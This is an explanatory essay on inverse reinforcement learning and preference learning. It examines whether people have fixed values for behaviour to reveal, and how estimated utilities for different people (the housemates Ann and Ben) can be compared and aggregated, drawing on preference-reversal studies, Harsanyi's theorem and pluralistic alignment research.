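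Some people make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries films of every genre before discovering that she prefers thrillers. They assume that her reward function is fixed but that she learns about it only from experience. The observer sees what she chooses but never how much she enjoyed it.

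Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can predict what is best for her by assuming it is whatever she chose last time. Over any number of choices, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. But they also prove that no method can guarantee to learn how much she prefers the best option, because she may settle on it and then behave like someone who never makes mistakes.

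The prospects are better if she becomes Boltzmann-rational as she learns, and so still sometimes chooses worse options. The observer can look for the reward function that would produce the overall frequencies of her choices, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error of this method is bounded. This requires a known β and a fixed total for the rewards. They conjecture similar results for other measures of error.

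Once Ann has settled into a routine for her evenings, a mediator can learn from her behaviour how much she would mind giving way, but only if she still makes mistakes and the mediator understands what kind they are.

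## Is there a fixed set of values for behaviour to reveal?

To model Ann's mistakes, an observer needs a standard that they depart from. So far, that standard has been a fixed reward function of her own. Saarinen doubts that people have one. There are several reasons to share his doubt, some much stronger than others, and one concerns how researchers write values down more than whether people have them.

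### The party you shouldn't leave early

Saarinen argues that the right value to act on can change with small details of the situation. He says it is usually fine to leave a party early, but probably not your sister's bachelorette party. Even someone who values kindness specifically during conflicts will meet conflicts in which blunt honesty is better. If every value has exceptions like these, no reward function that an observer infers from behaviour will hold in all cases, because the observer may always have missed a detail that matters.

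These examples are intuitions, and Saarinen doesn't expect them to convince many people on their own, but they show how a reward function with too few states can go wrong. Suppose 14 of Ann's hundred evenings were Fridays, and she had guests on 10 of those and on 2 of the other 86. An observer who fits the two groups separately will find that guests are worth 0.9 more than quiet on a Friday, and that quiet is worth 3.7 more than guests on any other day. The earlier estimate, that quiet is worth 2 more than guests, fits neither group.

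The obvious reply is to include the day of the week in the state. The state can include every detail that affects what Ann wants, such as whose party it is, and then one fixed reward function covers every case. A utility function over whole histories can also express wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise.

However, the more detail the states include, the less the reward function predicts. Ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 possible situations. Most of them will never come up in a hundred evenings, so Ann's record contains no evidence of how she would choose in them. In the extreme case, every evening is its own state, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she did on each date fits her record perfectly but can't predict what she will do tomorrow.

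Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If utility may depend on the whole sequence, an observer can't distinguish a sensible utility function that favours apples from one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence. Reward functions are useful in practice because they are compact. Even a complete list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the universe, they add, would offer little or no guidance in a new situation.

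Researchers can recover some predictions by assuming that the details combine in a simple way, for example that a friend's birthday adds the same amount to the value of guests on any day of the week. Ten details then require eleven numbers instead of 1,024. But Saarinen's examples call this assumption into question, since he thinks that one further detail can overturn all the others. The reply therefore works logically, but whether a rich reward function predicts anything new depends on how much regularity there is in people's preferences. The learner also has to find out which details matter to the person. As Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, people may keep track of their situation differently from how the researcher models it, so the learner has to work out what the states are as well as what they are worth.

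### Preferences that depend on the question

Experiments with gambles provide stronger evidence. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. In every pair, one bet (the P bet) had the better chance of winning and the other (the $ bet) had the bigger prize. In three experiments with 261 male students, people who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet.

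*Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives a typical pair of bets, one with 28 chances in 36 of winning $10 and the other with 3 chances in 36 of winning $100. The average winnings are similar, at $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

A later experiment with 24 people, which *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* reports, offered each choice twice and also asked for bids:

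| | P bet | Neither | $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen both times | 66% of pairs | 21% | 13% |
| Higher bid | 28% of pairs | 10% | 61% |

People must have chosen the P bet twice and still bid more for the $ bet in at least 27 per cent of pairs, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups of pairs.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the bet's other features, whereas a choice has no such natural starting point. In the later experiment, people took an average of 6.9 seconds to bid and 4.3 to choose, which at least suggests that they were doing something different. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* still describes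 the pattern as robust after more than half a century of research.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. He favours the view that people often construct their preferences while answering. An IRL algorithm given only choices would not detect this problem. It would infer that the P bet is better and predict further choices well. But if Ann is like the people in these experiments, the ranking of quiet and guests inferred from her log could be the opposite of the one inferred from her answers to a mediator's questions.

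One could treat the reversal as another bias, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the bias is in the prices or the choices, as we would expect from the theorem about planners and rewards. If people don't adjust their prices far enough, the observer can correct for this and take the ranking from choices as the true one. But people may instead pay too much attention to the odds when they choose between bets, in which case the prices give the true ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic saw no need to call the behaviour irrational.

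Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people build preferences out of reasons. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or honesty, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. Someone choosing between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good.

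A reward function can't represent a person's inability to compare two options, because it gives each option a number, and either the numbers are equal or one is larger. If Ann had guests on exactly half of her evenings, we would infer from the Boltzmann model that she is indifferent. But if she were indifferent, an extra £5 for one kind of evening would be enough to make her choose it, whereas if she can't compare the two, she may be just as undecided after one of them improves a little.

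### People who will want something else later

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) with a problem about planning. A rational decision depends on your beliefs and values, so if your values are going to change, a decision that is rational today may look irrational to your future self, who has to live with it.

Some changes in behaviour are compatible with fixed values. A film-goer who discovers that she prefers thrillers may have had that taste all along. Someone who gives up smoking after reading about the risks may have changed only her beliefs. In such cases, a machine could aim for what the person would want if she were better informed.

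Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution but describe changes that it doesn't cover. People's values drift. People may also change their values on purpose, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it. And they adapt to what is available, so someone in an oppressive situation may stop wanting what she can't have. In these cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, and it isn't obvious which a machine should serve. A machine that serves whatever the person currently wants may also end up manipulating her preferences.

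The evidence is mostly everyday experience, but it is hard to deny that people sometimes change in these ways. An observer can still fit a separate reward function to each year of Ann's life, and each may be accurate. Decisions that affect several years at once are harder. If Ann is considering a ten-year lease in a building that bans parties, the log of her present evenings suggests that she should sign, but it contains no evidence about what she will want by the end of the lease.

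### Means that look like ends

People want many things only for the sake of something else, and a single reward function doesn't record which ones. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a woman who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. An IRL algorithm might assign reward to being vaccinated, which would misrepresent her and give no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

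He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o from what it is worth in itself and what it leads to:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and each xᵢ is another outcome that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on an outcome x is the difference that o makes to expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

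The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 25 to 5 per cent. The impact is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. If a sore arm is worth −0.5 to her, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 in total. If she then learns that she is already immune to flu, the impact falls to zero and being vaccinated is worth −0.5, but a machine that had stored 1.5 as the reward would keep booking appointments for her.

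This is an argument against a way of representing values, not really against fixed values. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts, and he thinks their structure makes them easier to predict. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour has never revealed that he doesn't want one there. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because scorpions threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. A machine that could infer values from other values in this way would need to observe far less behaviour.

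His criticism also applies to some methods more than others. An IRL algorithm with a model of what vaccines do can attribute Miriam's choice to a negative reward for flu. But a positive reward for vaccination would also explain her choice, and this ambiguity is much like the one that potential shaping creates.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage the wrong explanation can do. We can adapt its example, which has three abstract states, to Ann. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of cleaning is worth −1, and a reunion with old friends is worth 100. On each ordinary day, there is a 1 in 100 chance that an opportunity to hold a reunion will come up, and she has to spend a day cleaning before the reunion. If she takes every opportunity, she averages 0.97 a day.

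Suppose a machine has learned all of this correctly, except that it assigns a reward of 5 to a day of cleaning because it has seen how keen Ann is to clean before a reunion. With these rewards, holding reunions averages 1.03 a day, while cleaning every day and never holding a reunion averages 5. So the machine keeps cleaning for ever, and Ann's actual average is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

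Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to this result in their example, if the final goal is valuable enough and the opportunities are rare enough. They also show that a common method of reward learning produces this confusion. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens within each stretch. If they also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to, and each stretch is a single step, the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the reward.

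Van Roy describes a similar result from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on human comparisons of short clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

The result about reward learning holds for any MDP, but Marklund and colleagues prove that the confusion does severe harm only in one very small example, and leave a more general proof to future work. They expect the problem to arise where rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in. One remedy is to include people's expectations about what happens next in the model of how they make comparisons, so that the algorithm can learn reward and long-run value separately.

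### When the person doesn't know either

Cooperative IRL assumes that the person already knows her reward function and that only the robot has to learn it. Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem about planners and rewards with Mindermann, thinks this assumption is false but harmless in many circumstances. In his view, people have partial models of the world, with clear preferences in each. To have an overall reward function, they would have to combine these models, which they haven't yet done.

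In Armstrong's example, a machine asks someone what they really want, and they say money and confirm that they are sure. If people know their reward functions, the machine can accept this answer and start maximising money. If people have only partial models, the answer probably came from a model in which money brings its usual benefits, so the machine has a reason to keep asking. It can ask about cases where money doesn't bring those benefits, such as having a lot of it but being unable to buy anything and being despised by everyone.

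An example with invented probabilities shows how much the machine's conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose the machine starts with a 10 per cent chance that money is all the person wants. If people know their rewards and give a wrong answer only once in a hundred times, independently each time, the two answers raise this chance to 99.9 per cent. If instead half of the people who also want other things would say "money" and then stand by it, the two answers raise it to only 18 per cent.

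The assumption that people have a fixed set of values rarely matters for small decisions. Ann knows well enough whether she would like a cup of tea. The assumption becomes dangerous when a powerful system takes an answer that was good enough for ordinary life and applies it to circumstances she has never thought about.

One could object that combining the models only brings out values that were already implicit in the person's brain, since otherwise she would have no reason to care about the result. But she might care about it because she already cares about thinking things through properly, even though she doesn't yet have a view about where that will lead. It also seems plausible that everyday wishes, such as having a pleasant evening, exist before any reflection, whereas preferences about the distant future don't yet exist in enough detail to act on. If the result depends on which imaginary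 cases the machine presents, its questions help to create the values they are meant to discover.

### Stable preferences and useful summaries

Many preferences seem stable. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, a study of choices about health, people who were close to indifferent between two options repeated their choice 76 per cent of the time. The study also estimated how they valued certain outcomes, and repeating the procedure gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93). *Experience and rationality under risk* found that people repeated 70.8 per cent of their choices near indifference, and that those who switched did not systematically switch in one direction.

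We would expect this if people had fixed preferences and sometimes failed to act on them. Someone who follows a fixed preference 86 per cent of the time will make the same choice twice about 76 per cent of the time. But these studies repeated the same question in the same form, and a person who constructs her answer the same way each time will also repeat herself. The reversals between choices and prices are repeatable too. This reply therefore supports inferred preferences only for one kind of choice and one way of asking, over a period too short for people's values to change much.

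Another reply is that a reward function can usefully summarize what Ann does even if nothing in her head corresponds to it. The weights that predicted the routes of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers were useful in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize reward functions but accept them for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They don't expect a summary from one context to apply in another.

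If this reply is right, the observer can no longer call any of Ann's evenings errors. If two summaries predict her present behaviour equally well but differ on what she would want in a new job, neither is correct until she takes the job. And if the figure of 2 only summarises how often Ann stays in, it isn't clear why Ben should give up a party because of it.

### Learning without a fixed target

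To solve this, Pettigrew averages what a person's past, present and future selves believe and, separately, how much they value each outcome. He then recommends the action with the highest expected utility. The weights in the averages depend on how connected the present self is to each of the others. A past self gets more weight if it made sacrifices for the present one, as in Saarinen's example of Tom, who spent years mastering the French horn and suddenly thinks of studying physics. A future self gets more weight if it will share more of the present self's beliefs, hopes and fears.

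The weights can change the decision, as Saarinen shows with a choice about how much of one's income to save for retirement:

| Share saved | Future self's utility | Present self's utility | Past self's utility | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 50, 25 and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |

Saarinen objects that a person who expects to become an authoritarian would have to take those future values into account now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that dividing a person into time slices ignores what makes them a single person. The result can also depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, for example whether rain counts as one possibility or as several amounts of rain. Pettigrew's method also requires more inference than ordinary IRL, because someone has to estimate a utility function for every self and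 put them all on the same scale.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposes a procedure that can keep revising its own standards. It uses quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the top few per cent of their options. Taking the best option would be riskier if the measure of "best" were faulty. As Saarinen describes the procedure, people choose a task, specify several collections of question-answering systems that they expect to perform it safely, and give a rule for ranking the systems in each collection.

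The procedure keeps the top few per cent of each collection. It then pairs up the collections and draws one system at random from each. One of these systems proposes a new collection, the other proposes a ranking rule, and the procedure again keeps the top few per cent. It repeats this until another round would change nothing. Nobody has to declare any set of values final, because another round is always possible.

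Saarinen finds this the most promising framework he reviews, though he admits that it is still sketchy and that he is unsure how to program it. He expects each round to improve on the last because the systems doing the vetting have passed earlier rounds. That seems optimistic, since the procedure might also stop changing because the remaining systems share a mistake, especially if the people who specified the first collections made the same one.

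Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to IRL. They replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each value, and assume that each person j gives each value a weight w:

Rⱼ(s, a) = wⱼ₁R₁(s, a) + wⱼ₂R₂(s, a) + …

The method learns how far each action in each state promotes each value, and how much weight each person gives each value. Suppose there are two values, rest and companionship. A quiet evening scores 3 for rest and 0 for companionship, and an evening with guests scores 0 and 2. If Ann's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the quiet evening is worth 2.4 to her and the one with guests 0.4, the same difference of 2 as before. An observer can also use her weights to score an evening she has never had. Tea with one friend, which scores 2 for each value, would be worth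 2 to her, a little less than a quiet evening.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes on a road network like Shanghai's. In the second, the values are correlated, which makes it harder to learn how much weight a person gives each one. The method shows more about why someone prefers an option than a single reward function does. But the researchers must choose the values in advance, and each person's weights are fixed, so the method still assumes there are fixed values for behaviour to reveal.

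Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target should instead be a set of norms that suit the AI system's role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Preferences are then only evidence. For a general-purpose assistant, the norm is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants or assume that a preference from one context applies in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It leaves room for the person's values to change but doesn't manipulate them.

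They point out that developers already do something similar when they ask people to judge how helpful or harmless a language model's answers are. The judges compare each answer with a standard and don't have to want the answer for themselves. Developers could train an assistant in the same way, using judgements about what good assistance involves.

This approach handles Armstrong's example well, because a good assistant would not accept "money" as the final answer. But people may disagree about what a good assistant should do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that for society to decide. They acknowledge that the assistant still has to learn what each user wants. If it had to choose one evening for both Ann and Ben, it would need to estimate how much each would mind giving way, although it could check the estimate with them before acting on it.

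## Can the estimates for different people be compared and added?

A mediator choosing one evening for both housemates needs to know whether Ann would lose more from a party than Ben would from a quiet night. Records of what each does alone can't show this, because choices determine a person's utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary.

Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't affect which option has the highest total, since it raises every option equally, but multiplying them can. If quiet is worth 2 more than guests to Ann, and guests are worth 1 more than quiet to Ben, the sum favours quiet by 1. Tripling Ben's utilities wouldn't change any of his choices, but the sum would then favour guests by 1. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) make the same point about MDPs in *Policy Aggregation*. Doubling one person's reward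 function leaves her own best policy unchanged, but it may change the policy that maximises the group's total.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that he took to justify adding utilities. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and the group's ranking also follows some expected utility function. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi showed that under these conditions the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities (give or take a constant):

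W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Even if the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, any positive weights will do. For Ann and Ben, weights of 1 and 1 meet every condition and so do weights of 1 and 3, but the first pair gives a quiet evening and the second gives guests. Requiring equal weights doesn't help until the units of utility are fixed, because multiplying Ben's utilities by three has the same effect as multiplying his weight by three. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, mentions later theorems that reach equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, which is roughly that it shouldn't matter which person has which utility. But swapping Ann's utility level for Ben's makes sense only if a given level already means the same for both.

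Amartya Sen and John Weymark had a different objection. They accepted that Harsanyi had perhaps shown that overall good is a sum of utilities, but these utilities represent choices among gambles, and he had not connected them with well-being. Suppose three evenings would give Ann 0, 25 and 100 units of well-being, and she is indifferent between the middle one and a coin toss between the other two. In expected utility theory, the middle evening's utility must then be halfway between the other two, so her utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her well-being. Suppose Ben's utilities are also the square roots of his well-being. A plan that gives each of them 36 units of well-being has a total utility of 12, while a plan that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing has a total utility of 10. Maximising total utility therefore means choosing the plan with less well-being (72 units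 against 100), which a utilitarian in the usual sense would not do.

Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection, which assumes that "well-being" already names a precise quantity, so that there is a fact about whether Ann's middle evening gives her 25 units or 50. Greaves thinks the word was never that precise. If she is right, it could just as well refer to the quantity that choices among gambles measure, and Harsanyi did as much to defend utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

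That seems a good reply to the worry about what utility measures within one life, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's utility against another's. It also gives less support to IRL than to Harsanyi, since Ann's figure of 2 is the logarithm of the odds of her staying in and doesn't come from gambles.

### One set of records, two verdicts

The Boltzmann model may appear to supply the missing unit, because it turns frequencies into numbers. However, the frequencies fix only β times the difference in reward, and the observer got 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben by setting β to 1 for both. Suppose instead that Ben is simply less consistent than Ann:

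| Ben's β | How much more guests are worth to Ben | Predicted share of evenings with guests | With Ann's 2 for quiet, the sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Quiet, by 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | Neither |
| 0.25 | 4 | 73% | Guests, by 2 |

All three rows fit Ben's hundred evenings equally well, and no number of further evenings of the same kind would distinguish between them. The sum is higher for guests whenever Ann's β is more than twice Ben's.

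A common β therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently. Ben may be inconsistent because he is distracted and forgets to invite anyone. Or, as economists interpret the same model, he may choose perfectly well but have private circumstances that vary more than Ann's, because his friends work irregular shifts. Neither seems a good reason to give his wishes less weight.

Better data on people's consistency would not solve this problem, because β has meaning only relative to the unit of reward. The claim that Ben's β is a quarter of Ann's already assumes a common scale for both housemates' rewards.

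An observer could look for something that both housemates value equally and use it as a yardstick. Suppose an evening without heating would be equally bad for both. Given the choice, Ann avoids the cold on 95 evenings out of 100 and Ben on 68. The logarithms of the odds are 2.94 and 0.75, so Ben's β is about a quarter of Ann's, and his preference for guests is worth about 3.9 of her units. Their summed utility is now higher with guests. This result depends on the assumption that they mind the cold equally, which nothing in their choices supports. *Relatively Rational* makes a much stronger assumption, that people share all their utilities.

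Money is the usual yardstick. Let Δ be the difference in reward between quiet and guests for Ann, and let a pound be worth m to her. If someone offers her x pounds to have people round,

P(quiet) / P(guests) = exp[β(Δ − mx)]

She is equally likely to choose either option when x = Δ/m, whatever β is. A series of offers would therefore remove β from the comparison, but the result would depend on how much a pound is worth to each person. Suppose Ann would want £30 to put up with guests and Ben would want £20 to go without them. Quiet has the higher total in pounds. But if Ben is poorer and a pound is worth twice as much to him, guests have the higher total in utility. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects to such schemes because rich people tend to get less utility from each extra dollar, so a wealthy minority can buy the policy it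 prefers by bidding enough.

### The same range for everyone

Another remedy is to stretch or shrink each person's utilities until the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1:

U′ = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

With only two options this is no use to the housemates. Quiet gets 1 from Ann and 0 from Ben, guests get the reverse, and the result is the same tie as in a vote. It becomes more informative with a compromise. Ann's estimated value for tea with one friend was a little below that of a quiet evening. Let Ben like tea slightly better than quiet:

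| | Quiet | Tea | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.85 | 1 |
| Ann, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum after scaling | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

Ben's figures already run from 0 to 1. Quiet has the highest total before scaling, but tea narrowly leads afterwards. The scaled result would be the same if Ben's β were 0.25, because dividing by his range cancels β.

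Instead of a common β, the method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. One argument for this is that if being well off consists only in having one's preferences satisfied, then two people who both get what they most want are equally well off, and so are two people who both get what they least want. Many people would doubt the premise because it leads to this conclusion. Under this assumption, someone who hardly cares how she spends her evenings gets as much influence as someone who can't sleep with people in the flat. Short records make this worse, because a person who doesn't care will still choose one option, say, 52 times out of 100 by luck, and scaling stretches that chance difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

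The result also depends on which options are listed. If we add a party with a live band, which Ann would rate at −8 and Ben would like as much as ordinary guests, Ann's range grows from 2 to 10. After scaling, quiet, tea and guests are worth 1, 0.96 and 0.8 to her. Guests now win with a total of 1.8, against 1.21 for tea. The band totals only 1, but adding it shrinks the scaled differences between Ann's other options to a fifth of what they were.

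### Ranking policies by volume

Voting rules avoid units by using only the order in which people rank the options. Under the Borda count, an option gets a point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Alamdari and colleagues wanted to use such rules on whole policies, which people can rank by expected return. Positive affine transformations of the rewards and potential shaping leave these rankings unchanged. But even a small MDP has far too many policies to list.

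They solve this by measuring volumes instead of counting. They describe each policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state (with later steps discounted if necessary). The possible occupancies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A person's Borda score for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies she likes less.

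For the housemates with two options, the solid is a line from "never quiet" to "always quiet". Ann prefers a policy with 70 per cent quiet evenings to 70 per cent of all policies, and Ben prefers it to the other 30 per cent. Their scores add up to 1 for every policy on the line, so the Borda count gives every policy the same total. A second rule, quantile fairness, selects the policy whose lowest score from anyone is as high as possible, which here is quiet on half of the evenings.

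With tea added, the set of possible mixtures is a triangle. The Borda count picks tea every evening. Quantile fairness picks tea on about 80 per cent of evenings and guests on the rest. Each housemate prefers this mixture to 52 per cent of all possible mixtures. Neither result depends on the β the observer assumes for Ann or for Ben.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, with everyone, however many people there are and however strongly they disagree. The policy at the solid's centre of mass always reaches this score, but it can be a poor choice because it ignores what people want. The paper's algorithm therefore searches for the highest score that it can guarantee to everyone. For a proposed score, it estimates the return each person would need, then uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone the return they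 need. It raises the score if one does and lowers it if none does.

They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Warehouses become risky and then have incidents if nobody visits them, and each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses. The results below use returns scaled from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better:

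| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rule that maximised the sum of rewards did so by almost ignoring one person, but the design of the experiment strongly influenced this result. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each person's penalties by a random number, which with five people could be anything from 0.25 to 5. The sum included these differences, while the scores in the table were rescaled to remove them. The table is a fair test if the differences reflect only arbitrary units, but it is biased against adding rewards if some people really would lose twenty times as much as others from an incident.

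Using volumes also makes the result depend on how the programmer describes the choices, which is arbitrary. In the two-option example, the programmer might list guests with music and guests without music as separate actions, though neither housemate cares about the difference. Most of the possible mixtures would then consist mainly of evenings with guests, so Ann would prefer a mixture with even a modest share of quiet evenings to half of the possible mixtures. Quantile fairness would therefore cut the share of quiet evenings from 50 per cent to 29.

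Alamdari and colleagues also assume that IRL has recovered the rewards accurately, apart from their scale. This is a strong assumption because the volumes depend on how Ann ranks every policy, and an observer can infer that ranking only if Ann's mistakes take the form that the model assumes.

### Products and minimums in learning from feedback

Developers of language models face the same problem when they collect judgements from people who disagree. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) keep track of which party (a person or a group) made each comparison. They learn a separate reward function for each party before combining them.

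In one example, half of the population values three answers, A, B and C, at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If the developers pool the comparisons, each answer in any pair is preferred equally often, so a single reward model scores all three the same and doesn't show that B is a compromise. Training on that model may produce A or C by chance, which gives half of the population an answer it values at 0. Separate reward functions would show that B is a compromise, but adding them would still not favor B, since each answer has an average value of ½.

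Zhong and colleagues therefore consider a family of welfare functions. If vₘ is the value of a policy to party m and there are M parties, welfare is

W = [(1/M) Σ vₘ^α]^(1/α)

At α = 1 this is the average. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (Nash welfare), and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the value to the worst-off party (egalitarian welfare). B scores highest under both Nash and egalitarian welfare.

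These functions also need information that choices can't provide. The geometric mean makes sense only for positive values, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant, C₀, to every reward. It cancels out of every comparison that people make, but they acknowledge that it may affect which policy is best. With the unscaled figures for the housemates and a constant of 1, the product of values is 3 × 1 = 3 for quiet and 2.6 × 1.25 = 3.25 for tea, so tea wins. With a constant of 5, quiet wins by 35 to 34.65. The larger the constant, the more the product behaves like a sum. (In bargaining theory, the disagreement point settles where zero is.)

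Changing one person's units doesn't normally change which option has the highest product, since doubling all of Ann's values doubles the product for every option. But it can if we add a fixed constant to each person's reward before multiplying. With a constant of 2, tea beats quiet by 8.1 to 8. If we double Ann's rewards but keep the constant at 2, quiet beats tea by 12 to 11.7. This matters because the choice model sets β to 1 for every party, so a party whose judges are careful will appear to have more at stake. The egalitarian rule also depends on the units, and on where each person's zero lies.

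Zhong and colleagues offer a second method for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as those of a party that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The method averages margins across the parties, where a party's margin is how much more often it prefers one option to the other. It then finds a lottery over options that no rival beats on average. It uses no utilities, and so no units, but the more consistent chooser still has the advantage. Ann's margin for quiet is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and Ben's margin for guests is 0.46, so quiet wins.

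Learning many reward functions takes more data than learning one. To reduce the cost, Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few ingredients. With d features, r ingredients and n comparisons from each party, the error in each party's reward is at most proportional to

√{[r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ)] / n}

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The term with d is the cost of finding the ingredients, and the parties share it, so Ben's judgements help the developers to learn Ann's reward even though the two disagree.

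In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, this method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than the alternatives did. Learning each party's reward separately gave steadily better results with more data but remained less accurate than this method. Pooling left a substantial gap even at 3,000 comparisons per party. Giving every party equal weight in the pool didn't help, which suggests that the gap came from discarding the labels rather than from some parties supplying more comparisons than others.

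The remedies differ in what they are sensitive to:

| Rule | Does it matter if we double all of Ann's values? | Does it matter if we add a constant to them? | Can an unchosen extra option matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No | No |
| Sum after scaling from 0 to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Borda count or quantile fairness over policies | No | No | Yes |
| Product (Nash welfare) | No | Yes | No |
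| Worst-off person (egalitarian welfare) | Yes | Yes | No |

### Comparisons that are only roughly right

Some economists would refuse to compare people. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins proposed that economists recommend only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Under that rule, they could not recommend any change to Ann and Ben, since any move between quiet, tea and guests makes one of them worse off. Another option is to set preferences aside and compare things like sleep and health, but then somebody has to weigh these against each other and explain why the same weights suit both housemates.

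Pivato looks for a position between full comparability and none. He imagines Zara, who is safe and healthy, as are her family and friends, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. If both lived in similar comfort, it might be impossible to say who was happier. But many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions, don't require that much precision.

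He also points out that people constantly make similar comparisons within their own lives. Someone deciding whether to start therapy or get an education is choosing among future selves with different personalities and desires. If she can do this competently, it would be odd if she could make no comparisons between herself and other people.

Pivato's model ranks combinations of a psychology and a set of circumstances. The ranking is consistent with each person's own preferences, but leaves many pairs of combinations from different people unranked. It requires only extreme comparisons between people. For any person in any situation, there must be some circumstances, possibly very bad ones, that would leave a given other person no better off than the first, and some that would leave them no worse off. He shows that even weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the efficient options to a relatively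 small set.

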